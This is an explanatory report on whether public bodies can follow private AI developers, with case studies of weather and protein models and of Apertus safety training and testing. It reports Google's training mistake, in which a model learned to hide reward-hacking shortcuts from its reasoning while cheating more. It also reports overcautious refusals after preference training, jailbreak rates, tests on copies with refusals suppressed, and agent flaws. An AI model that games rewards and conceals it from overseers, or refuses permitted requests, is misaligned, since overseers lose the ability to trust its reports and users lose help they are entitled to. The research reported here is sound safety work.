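By the time a public body with a fixed budget catches up with a model from 2026, companies will have released better ones. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year with no increase in training computation. At these rates, the public body needs about 1.8 years to match each year of frontier progress.

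It would match the first model after 1.5 years. It would take about 3.4 years from the start to match a frontier model released one year after the first, so by then it would be 2.4 years behind. Progress may be even faster now. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two before.

To stay 1.5 years behind, the public body would have to increase its compute as quickly as companies do. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold. At those rates, the public body's spending would have to rise 3.3-fold a year, from $18 million to almost $200 million within two years. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a developer can advance with slower growth in compute, but only if its methods improve quickly.

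### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

Building on a company's open-weight model puts a public body much closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

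Mozilla reached a similar figure with data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a person would need. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore:

5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Open-weight models trail by more than the average in some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's government AI institute estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent on a test of finding several facts in a very long text, while the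 open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent.

These figures compare companies with other companies, because the strongest open-weight models come from private developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which pay for their own large training runs and then release the weights. Public bodies' own models are further behind. Xu and colleagues, who built Apertus 1.5, write that fully open models still trail open-weight ones.

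A public body that downloads a model can end up more than four months behind. If it takes six months to adapt and test the model, the result will be about ten months behind on release. The body may also lack the hardware to run the largest models. On another index, Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below.

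### Depending on companies' releases

The greatest risk is that companies will stop releasing weights. They have no duty to continue, and a company whose model takes the lead may prefer to sell access. A public body could keep using the copies it had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the most capable models each year.

The history of SEA-LION suggests that losing one supplier is manageable. AI Singapore has used models from four companies and kept its own tests throughout. It can also reuse the regional text it has collected, and adapting another model takes little computing. But if all its suppliers closed their models, it would have to pretrain its own, which would take several hundred times as much computing as an adaptation.

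Mozilla's September 2026 edition reported that, within six weeks, a major American laboratory had returned to releasing open weights and the US government had debated and rejected a ban.

#### Licences and undisclosed data

Companies can change the licence for their next model, and if the current licence is revocable, as Llama's is, they may also be able to withdraw permission to use existing copies. A public service that depends on such a model could have to replace it at short notice. A model with a permissive, irrevocable licence avoids this risk, which can justify choosing it over a rival that scores slightly higher.

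When a developer keeps its training data secret, a public body reusing the model cannot check whether the developer respected copyright or websites' refusals to have their content collected, so it may be unable to meet its own rules. It also cannot tell whether the training data included the test questions, which would make the model's scores too high.

Test questions are common even in public training datasets. Xu and colleagues compared their post-training data with 595 tests. They flagged 9,114 examples in one multilingual dataset, and a manual check of 100 suggested that about 71 percent were translated test questions. The team could remove them because it had the data, but a project that continues training a company's model can clean only the data it adds.

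#### Restrictions on Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so politics can limit which ones a public body may use. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In their report, covered by the news site The Record, they called companies' growing use of these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years.

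The recommendation is not law, but it could directly affect public research because contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories. A laboratory that had built its tools on Qwen would have to switch to an American model, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and redo its adaptation and testing.

It is less clear how such a rule would treat indirect use. Prelude copies the design of a Chinese model but none of its parameters, while Apertus 1.5 was trained partly on answers that Chinese models generated or evaluated. A ban on running Chinese models would affect neither, but a ban on anything derived from them might cover Apertus 1.5. A public body that records which models contributed to each dataset, as the Swiss team does, could find and replace the affected examples, but it would still have to repeat the training that used them.

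## Weather forecasting and protein structure as test cases

In both weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, companies made the breakthrough using data from public science, and public bodies then took up their methods. Huawei and Google used the public weather archive of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to train models that beat the centre's own forecasts. ECMWF then trained a world-class AI weather model of its own, using computing time worth about $10,000 at cloud prices. In protein research, university-led groups have followed Google DeepMind, though none has fully matched its latest model, AlphaFold 3.

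### The ERA5 archive

ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to national weather services. Its physics-based program, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), solves the equations that govern the atmosphere on a global grid. Each forecast starts from an "analysis", an estimate of the current weather that combines new observations with an earlier short forecast.

ERA5 applies this procedure to the past. ECMWF produced it for the European Union's Copernicus programme by running a single 2016 version of the IFS over decades of old observations. It records hourly temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at points about 31 kilometres apart and at 37 pressure levels. The record takes up more than 2 petabytes, and anyone can download it. A neural network can learn from this record far more easily than from raw observations, which have gaps and come from instruments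 that changed over the years.

### Company models trained on ERA5

Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Pangu-Weather*, presented the first AI model to beat the IFS on every quantity they compared, from one hour to one week ahead. The researchers worked for Huawei and trained the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), a standard score in forecasting:

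RMSE = √(average of (forecast − actual value)²)

One common test of weather models is how well they predict pressure patterns about 5 kilometres above the ground. In five-day forecasts, Pangu-Weather's error was 296.7, 11 percent lower than the IFS's 333.7.

AI weather models make long forecasts by taking their own output as the next input, so errors build up with each step. Huawei's team reduced the number of steps by training four networks, which predict the weather 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps with the 24-hour network, compared with 28 for a model that predicts only six hours at a time.

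Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which followed in December 2022, forecasts in six-hour steps. The team trained it first on single steps and then on sequences of up to 12 steps, or three days, so it had to learn to handle errors in its own earlier predictions (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). It beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and forecast length, and beat Pangu-Weather on 99 percent of the 252 results that Huawei's team had presented.

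RMSE can favour AI models unfairly, because it rewards vague forecasts. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 in both towns, so its squared error averages 200 per town. A forecast of 10 metres per second for both towns describes weather that cannot happen, but it scores better because its squared error is always 100 per town.

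Models trained to minimise squared error blur their forecasts at longer range, while the IFS does not. To check how much this mattered, Lam and colleagues blurred both forecasts by whatever amount gave each its best score. GraphCast still scored better on 88 percent of the targets, so blurring explains little of its lead.

### ECMWF's own model

ECMWF introduced an experimental version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in October 2023, 11 months after Huawei's paper. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a design based on GraphCast and an earlier model by the researcher Ryan Keisler. ECMWF moved the system to a finer grid in February 2024.

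In that version, an encoder condenses the weather at 542,080 grid points into 40,320 points. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then passes information between nearby points through 16 layers, and a decoder converts the result back to the original grid. The model takes in the current weather and that of six hours earlier, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. A 10-day forecast needs 40 of these steps and takes about two and a half minutes on one chip.

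The team trained AIFS on ERA5, first on six-hour forecasts and then on forecasts of up to three days, as DeepMind had done. It then fine-tuned the model on the IFS's daily analyses from 2019 and 2020, because live forecasts start from these analyses, which differ somewhat from ERA5.

| Model | Chips and training time | Chip-hours | H100-hours, roughly | Cost at $3 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
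| Pangu-Weather (Huawei) | 192 V100s, 15 days for each of four networks | 276,000 | 35,000 | $105,000 |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | 32 TPU v4s, four weeks | 21,500 | 6,000 | $18,000 |
| AIFS (ECMWF) | 64 A100s, one week | 10,750 | 3,400 | $10,000 |

The conversion to H100-hours uses the chips' peak speeds, and the costs leave out trial runs and salaries. Even so, all three models cost little compared with language models. Pretraining the largest Apertus model took more than 1,700 times as much computing as training AIFS. ECMWF also saved on trial runs by starting from a design that others had tested. A European award gave it access to Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy.

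#### Accuracy

In tests on 2022 weather, AIFS's errors were about 10 percent lower than the IFS's through most of the lower atmosphere. Its longer forecasts were as good as IFS forecasts with 12 hours less lead time. The difference between AIFS and GraphCast was much smaller, and each was more accurate for several weeks at a time.

AIFS predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than the IFS but underestimated their strength. Its short-range rain forecasts outside the tropics were also worse. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues later improved the rain forecasts substantially by building in physical limits, such as preventing negative rainfall values (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025).

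AIFS became fully operational on 25 February 2025 and runs alongside the IFS. ECMWF (2025) reported that it outperformed physics-based models by up to 20 percent on some measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. Because each forecast uses so little energy, ECMWF can run many with slight variations to estimate how likely different outcomes are. It put a set of 51 such forecasts into operation on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025).

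### Weather models in 2026

The second version of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026, together with a major upgrade of the IFS (ECMWF, 2026). This version of AIFS is the first to forecast waves and snow cover. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new version's errors in wave height are about 10 percent lower than those of the upgraded IFS.

The IFS upgrade changed the analyses from which AI models start. When ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS on the new analyses, the model's errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20 percent. ECMWF solved most of the problem by fine-tuning the second version on prototype analyses before the switch, though a small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic. Other developers who fine-tune on ECMWF's analyses can expect similar problems, and they may not get the new data as early.

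With the upgrade, ECMWF stopped running four company models that it had offered as an experiment: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) gives several reasons: the models were out of date, two did not forecast rain, and the German, Canadian and American weather services now run their own AI models.

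ECMWF's comparison covered only GraphCast and FourCastNet, and DeepMind and Nvidia had already produced successors to both, so it does not show that public models have overtaken private ones. But public weather services no longer need a company's model to offer AI forecasts. They also share some of the development work. ECMWF and several national services jointly built Anemoi, the open software behind AIFS, according to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026).

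The AI models still depend on the physics-based system, which produced ERA5 and produces the analyses from which both AIFS and the company models start. A government that closed it to save money would also deprive the AI models of those analyses.

### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Measuring one structure can take months or years of laboratory work. Scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. By 2021 they had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins.

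Protein structure prediction also had a trusted test, CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked research teams to predict structures that other scientists have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round by a wide margin. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

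AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences, usually from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, their amino acids are probably close to each other in the folded protein. One part of the network combines these clues into a description of how each pair of positions relates. Another part turns the description into three-dimensional coordinates, and the model repeats the process several times to refine them.

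Jumper and colleagues also extended the public data by using a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more sequences. They then trained a new network on the PDB and the high-confidence predictions.

### What the OpenFold retraining revealed

DeepMind released the trained AlphaFold 2 model but not its training code or prepared training data. OpenFold, an academic project, rebuilt both and published them. The data include millions of comparisons between related sequences, which would take another group millions of CPU-hours to compute, according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*.

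*OpenProteinSet* describes how a team retrained AlphaFold 2 on 44 A100 chips to produce OpenFold. On 90 parts of proteins from the next CASP round, OpenFold averaged 73.8 points out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The replication was not completely independent, because the team saved money by using DeepMind's original model to predict the extra training structures.

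Because the researchers had their own training code, they could examine the model at intermediate points during training. The review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* explains that separate training runs progressed similarly, with the model first learning a one-dimensional representation of the structure.

OpenFold's data also helped researchers investigate whether these models learn how proteins fold or partly remember examples. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* examined proteins that can switch between two very different shapes, and found all the structures it studied in OpenFold's list of about 132,000 training chains. A correct prediction for one of these proteins could therefore come from memory.

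Bryant and Noé tested this by retraining AlphaFold 2's design without the alternative shapes, an experiment nobody could have run with DeepMind's finished model alone. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that the new model predicted 57 percent of the missing shapes correctly but consistently failed on proteins that refold drastically. AlphaFold's design can generalise to modest changes in shape, but probably not to large ones.

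Many laboratories still lack the compute for a full retraining. *Interpreting forces as deep learning gradients improves quality of predicted protein structures* could not match the number of chips OpenFold had used, so it fine-tuned OpenFold's model on four A100s for about 12 days. This took roughly 1,150 GPU-hours, an amount available to an ordinary university group.

### AlphaFold 3 and its open replications

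AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind described the method in detail but restricted the model to non-commercial use, so drug companies could not use it in their own research. Two academic-led projects set out to build open versions.

#### Boltz

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November 2024, about six months after DeepMind's paper. They trained it on the Protein Data Bank and about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*). They published the model, code and data under a licence that permits commercial use. Some co-authors worked for the drug discovery companies Genesis Therapeutics and CHARM Therapeutics.

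Boltz-1 needed about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time. The number of training examples each model processed gives a similar ratio:

AlphaFold 3: 150,000 steps × 256 examples = 38 million

Boltz-1: 68,000 steps × 128 examples = 8.7 million

The team attributes part of the saving to improvements in design and data handling. It only had the resources to test these changes on smaller models, so nobody knows how much each contributed at full size.

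Wohlwend and colleagues reported that Boltz-1 was as accurate as the best commercial models, though this may have been a slight overstatement. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* ranks Boltz-1's successor, Boltz-2, above Boltz-1 but still slightly below AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which helps chemists judge whether a drug will be potent enough.

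#### OpenFold3

The OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit with academic and industry members, released the second preview of OpenFold3, its version of AlphaFold 3, in March 2026. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* describes training on 256 H100 GPUs, which have roughly 17 times the computing capacity of the 44 A100s used to retrain AlphaFold 2.

Much of this capacity came from donors. The team credits computing resources to the drug company Novo Nordisk, the Danish supercomputer Gefion, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the biotech company Absci and the University of Bristol. Of these, only Livermore and Bristol are clearly public research bodies. Amazon's cloud division hosts the training data.

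| Task | OpenFold3-preview2 compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins; proteins with RNA | Equal or ahead |
| DNA or RNA alone; proteins with proteins or DNA | Slightly behind |
| Proteins with small molecules | Behind overall |
| Antibodies with their targets | Behind, even with many more attempts |

Most of the differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. For small molecules, OpenFold3 makes 25 predictions and selects the one it scores highest. The gap to AlphaFold 3 is smaller when the team compares the best predictions instead of the selected ones, so OpenFold3 can produce good structures but often fails to select them.

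The OpenFold3 team had to search for errors for a long time, even though the method they were replicating had been published. In the previous version, for example, the program multiplied the identification numbers of protein chains instead of checking whether they matched. OpenFold3 now outperforms most other replications, but not Protenix-v1 from the Chinese company ByteDance, so private developers also produce some of the best replications.

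The PDB may not contain enough data for the next advance. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported in October 2025 that only about 2 percent of the public structures used for training include druglike molecules. Drug companies have thousands more such structures. Several companies plan to improve OpenFold3 together through federated training, the method proposed for hospital records. The combined model would learn from about 20,000 examples. If the companies keep it to themselves, public groups could fall behind again despite having an open design.

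### Conditions for following a private breakthrough

Weather forecasting and protein structure share five conditions that probably made it easier for public bodies to follow private developers. Both cases were successes, so they cannot prove that any single condition was necessary. General-purpose language models only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Weather | Protein structure | General-purpose language models |
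|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | ERA5 and daily analyses | PDB, with few druglike molecules | Web text, but not companies' user data |
| Published methods | Yes | Yes, even for AlphaFold 3 | Partly, mainly for open-weight models |
| Modest training cost | About $10,000 for AIFS | From 44 A100s to 256 H100s | About $200 million for 10²⁶ operations |
| Agreed accuracy test | Later observations | Unpublished structures | Many tests, no agreed overall measure |
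| Institution with users | Weather services | Laboratories and drug companies | Companies have most of the users |

#### Data and methods

ECMWF had at least as much weather data as Huawei or Google, so it could build its own AI forecasting model once it knew that the method worked. A public language project lacks the user conversations and commissioned problems that companies have, so it may copy a model's design exactly and still get a weaker model.

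Published methods seem to matter more than access to the finished model. DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, yet MIT built a close replica within about six months because the paper explained how to build one. The leading language model companies keep most of their methods secret, although open-weight developers disclose more.

#### Cost

A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 20,000 times as much compute as training AIFS. Because a model like AIFS needs so little compute, a weather centre can repeat a failed run the following week, which the Apertus team could not do with its largest model.

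This advantage may shrink as scientific models grow. OpenFold3 already depends on donated machines, and a consortium of universities might need a national supercomputer to build a successor six or ten times larger.

#### Tests

Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days, against data the model could not have trained on. CASP similarly tests predictions of protein structure against structures that have not been published. Test questions for language models, by contrast, often end up in training data. Language models also do so many different tasks that a high score on one is a poor guide to performance on the others. A public body may therefore struggle to tell whether its language model has caught up with those of private developers.

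Good tests can still miss real improvements. The second version of AIFS represents the large-scale rising and sinking of air more realistically than the first, but Clare and colleagues found that this did not directly improve its scores. ECMWF's meteorologists noticed the improvement because they also examined the physics of the forecasts.

#### Users

ECMWF already had a forecasting service, permanent staff and weather services that used its forecasts. It could run company models next to its own and give users an AI forecast without asking them to change supplier. In protein research, some users were drug companies with a commercial interest in an open model, which helps explain why they donated computing time and staff.

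A public general-purpose assistant would have to win users away from products they already know. Narrower language projects are in a better position. AI Singapore, for example, meets the cost condition almost as well as ECMWF does. But it relies on companies for its starting models, and its own test of regional languages is weaker evidence than CASP or checking forecasts against the next day's weather.

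## Making public models safe and testing private ones

Training the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 to follow its published charter took two hours on 128 chips, which would cost about $770 at cloud prices. Most public bodies that can build a model can therefore afford this kind of safety training. Testing is harder because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the safeguards away, so its developers also have to find out what the model can do without them. Public bodies can also try to make private models safer by testing them, but this usually depends on companies voluntarily granting access.

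### The Apertus charter

Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the Swiss AI Charter with the first Apertus models. It has 11 articles and runs a little over two pages. Many clauses would suit any assistant. The model should admit when it doesn't know an answer instead of guessing, refuse to help with violence even when the request sounds legitimate, and never present itself as a licensed professional. Other clauses reflect Swiss political traditions, such as a preference for consensus and local solutions. Article 10 requires that humans keep ultimate control and forbids self-preservation and power-seeking by the model.

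The team asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Among those who passed an attention check and expressed a view, average agreement was 97 percent. Agreement was lowest for the article on professional advice, at 93 percent.

This is weak evidence that the charter captures specifically Swiss values, since few people anywhere would object to accurate answers or to preventing harm. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning first, and collective decision-making, the most recognisably Swiss article, among the lowest.

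Some companies publish similar documents. The Swiss team also released the instructions it gave the model that judged the answers, so someone who disagrees with a clause can change it and retrain.

### How training applies the charter

For the first models, the team gave the full charter to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and asked it to rate answers to controversial questions from 1 to 9. Instead of taking the single most likely rating, it calculated an average:

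score = sum over ratings of (rating × the judge's probability of giving that rating)

The score is the average of the judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives a probability of 0.1 to a rating of 6, 0.6 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.2. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs. Training converted each result into a rank among ten of the model's own answers and made high-ranking answers more likely.

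The team checked the judge by having a model worsen good answers step by step and testing whether the judge's scores fell accordingly. The same Qwen model produced the worse answers and judged them, so the check could miss faults that Qwen does not detect.

For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues first trained both models on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called preference training. The smaller model then went through a separate charter stage:

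1. Apertus answers a prompt.
2. A Qwen model reads the answer and the charter, and writes feedback on how to follow the charter more closely.
3. Apertus receives the prompt again with the feedback attached, and the program records how likely it now finds each token of its first answer.
4. Training moves the model towards those probabilities when it sees the prompt alone.

This stage used 8,354 safety prompts. Together with preference training, it took less than 1 percent of the machine time used for the smaller model's continued pretraining.

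The next table shows the charter score after each stage and the share of prompts the model refused in a test of requests that sound harmful but are mostly harmless.

| After this stage | Charter score, 8 billion | Refusals, 8 billion | Charter score, 70 billion | Refusals, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4 | 3.6% | 41.7 | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 7.6% | 50.9 | 24.7% |
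| Preference training | 56.8 | 79.0% | 72.2 | 67.6% |
| Charter stage | 66.7 | 81.5% | not in the release | not in the release |

General preference training raised the smaller model's charter score more than twice as much as the charter stage did. This is plausible because much of the charter describes what people want from any assistant. A single score cannot show how well the model follows the more distinctive clauses, such as those on neutrality.

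Preference training also made the models far too cautious. Refusals rose enormously on the refusal test, though the exact rates mean little because some of the prompts deserve a refusal. Some questions about danger need an answer, such as a nurse asking which dose of a drug is dangerous. Xu and colleagues list this overcaution as a limitation and have not yet found a way to reduce it without weakening safety.

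The team left the charter stage out of the larger model because it appeared to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, the team found that the cause was a mismatch in tokenizer settings between two training runs. Once the team corrected the settings, the stage raised the larger model's charter score by only 2.4 points.

### Tests on copies without safeguards

Before each release, the Swiss team tests its candidate models by hand and can block the release if it finds a serious danger. For malicious uses, it also tests copies in which it has suppressed the internal activity that leads the model to refuse, so that it can see what information the model could provide without refusals.

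For version 1.5, the team worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. It also gave outside specialists early access. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government centre for protection against weapons of mass destruction, checked the models for knowledge about such weapons. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested their use in cyberattacks, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus looked at the overall risk.

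The copies without safeguards produced realistic-looking weapon instructions, but none were complete enough to use, and none added anything to what is already on the web. The models were less useful for cyberattacks than other common open-weight models. On requests related to child sexual abuse, version 1.5 refused much more reliably than version 1.0, and its copy without safeguards was no more compliant than similar copies of other models.

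These tests had limits:

- The weapons scenario assumed an attacker working at home, and it left out biological and nuclear weapons because they need special equipment or materials. That is reasonable for a medium-sized model but would not be for a frontier model.
- The team did not finish adding a planned test of emotional attachment to chatbots in time. It ran tests on self-harm but did not report the results, because it could not be sure they measured the right thing.
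- Safeguards were weaker in Serbian. The models consistently warned users about harmful health advice in the other four languages, but not in Serbian. This is worrying for a project that covers so many languages, since the team could test only a few.

Even this fully open project keeps its manual test questions secret because they could help an attacker, but it provides its review of the tests on request.

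### Safety scores

Standard tests allow a comparison with other models. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 1.0, 8 billion | Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Llama 3.3, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 35.2 | 26.5 | 29.1 | 21.0 | 1.6 | 39.2 |
| Correct answers on a test of social bias | 65.2 | 67.6 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
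| Toxic text in several languages | 4.7 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Correct answers on hazardous knowledge | 51.4 | 53.5 | 56.7 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 57.1 |

The first row combines plain harmful requests with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The smaller Apertus improved mostly on plain requests, whose success rate fell from 16.2 to 1.3 percent. Jailbreaks still worked 31.5 percent of the time, compared with 39.0 percent for version 1.0. For the first release, the team deliberately left defending against jailbreaks to whoever deploys the model.

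Alibaba's Qwen3.5 resisted harmful requests far better than Apertus, but Meta's Llama 3.3 did worse than Apertus, so a company's larger resources do not guarantee a safer model. Apertus produced more toxic text than its predecessor, although the rate remained fairly low.

Factual errors are a more everyday risk. On short questions about real subjects, the smaller Apertus 1.5 gave a wrong answer 71.5 percent of the time, about the same as before, and the larger one got worse. Both models got much better at recognising invented subjects, and the smaller one declined to answer questions about them 87 percent of the time, up from 27 percent.

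The models also sometimes name another developer as their maker, especially in less common languages. The team checked its post-training data and found nothing that would teach them this. It suspects that training on text from other models caused the error in a way that searching the data cannot reveal.

### Prelude 9B, a model without safeguards

OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B as a base model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. In its announcement, OpenEuroLLM warned against using the model as a chatbot without further training and safety measures, and promised a post-trained version within weeks.

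Releasing Prelude was not necessarily careless, because researchers need base models to study what each later stage changes, and the Swiss team publishes its base models too. The lack of a safeguard does little to help determined attackers if they could easily have removed it. The people most at risk are well-meaning users of a product whose developer ignored the warning. The Swiss team also offers such developers a safer version, but OpenEuroLLM did not yet have one when it released Prelude.

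### Inspection against control

Full openness lets outsiders find problems that the developers missed. Before the release of Apertus 1.5, the company OnPrem.ai found that the larger model could request data from another program and then make up the reply. A faulty setting caused this, and the team corrected it. Researchers have also used the models' internal activity to predict false statements and to detect repetitive text before it appears. The team publishes copies of the models from different points in training, so researchers can study when an unsafe behaviour first develops.

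A company that runs its own model can control it in other ways. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers filters that work while the model answers, monitoring after launch, action against abusive accounts, and an access programme for trusted users. If the company finds a new danger, it can change the model for everyone or switch it off.

None of this works on weights that someone has already downloaded. The Swiss team asks people to accept its rules before downloading Apertus, but the licence lets them share copies. Tan and colleagues argue that open models are often less safe than closed ones because volunteers and underfunded organisations can't keep up the necessary testing and monitoring.

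According to Xu and colleagues, the main protection against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its safety training. This is a sound argument for releasing a model that trails others, because an attacker could download a stronger one anyway. The argument weakens as public bodies catch up. A public model that led the field in biology or hacking would give attackers new capabilities, and nobody could recall it. The public body would then have to remove dangerous knowledge before or during pretraining, or offer the strongest version only through a service it controls.

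### An accidental experiment at Google

Public teams can also learn from companies' safety research. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's work on the model, including the results of a training mistake.

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Developers may penalise such shortcuts. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them in its reasoning.

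The model mostly learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. According to a passage from the full report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

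If those features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the figures can be combined:

| Per 100 shortcuts at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model was cheating more, and silent cheating had quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts, or a large improvement if they counted suspicious words.

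In a comparable run without the mistake, the model mentioned cheating about equally often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning cheating. But this was a single small run, not part of any model Google offers to users, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

#### What a public team can adopt

The simplest lesson is to hide the written reasoning from whatever grades the answer, which takes almost no extra work. The Apertus 1.5 team already avoided the problem in the preference and charter stages because both ran with written reasoning switched off. The team would need to take more care if it later used a judge to train the reasoning mode.

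A team can also compare, at several points during training, what a model's solutions do with what appears in its reasoning. Outsiders could do this for Apertus, since its published versions include one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. A university could deliberately repeat Google's mistake with a small open model, varying the strength of the penalty to test whether the effect is general. The researchers could then publish all the data.

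Companies' test designs are also useful. An informal update from Google DeepMind describes a test in which a model must speed up a program without editing the script that times it. A second model then checks how often the first one cheated. A public laboratory could build a similar test within weeks.

#### What companies withhold

The same DeepMind team studied its models' behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. A public laboratory does not have such data, so it can test for the failures it thinks of but may miss those that occur in everyday use.

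Companies also choose when to publish safety reports. Fortune (2025) wrote in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, despite promising governments that it would publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google said it had tested the model before release, and it published a short report after the public had begun using the model.

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index, gave Google credit for naming its web crawlers and explaining how sites can opt out, but none for disclosing how it acquired its training data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a reported unsafe behaviour came from the data.

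### Government institutes that test private models

Some governments try to influence private developers directly. Britain founded its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million ($88 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Anthropic spent more than that annual budget on computing and infrastructure on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million to set it up in 2024. Both institutes compete for specialists with the companies they test, but offer public-sector pay.

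In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

The institutes have also published findings that the companies might not have volunteered. In December 2025 the British institute reported on more than 30 advanced models and said it had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested. It also found that some safeguards had improved. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later.

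#### Effect on companies' models

The clearest effects are fixes to particular products. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that the American institute had found in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also strengthened its protections against biological misuse after the British institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

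These cases support only a modest version of the claim that public bodies can steer AI development. Testers have made existing products safer, but the companies still decided which capabilities to build and when to release them, and neither institute was founded with the legal power to stop a release. The companies might also have found some of the flaws through their own tests.

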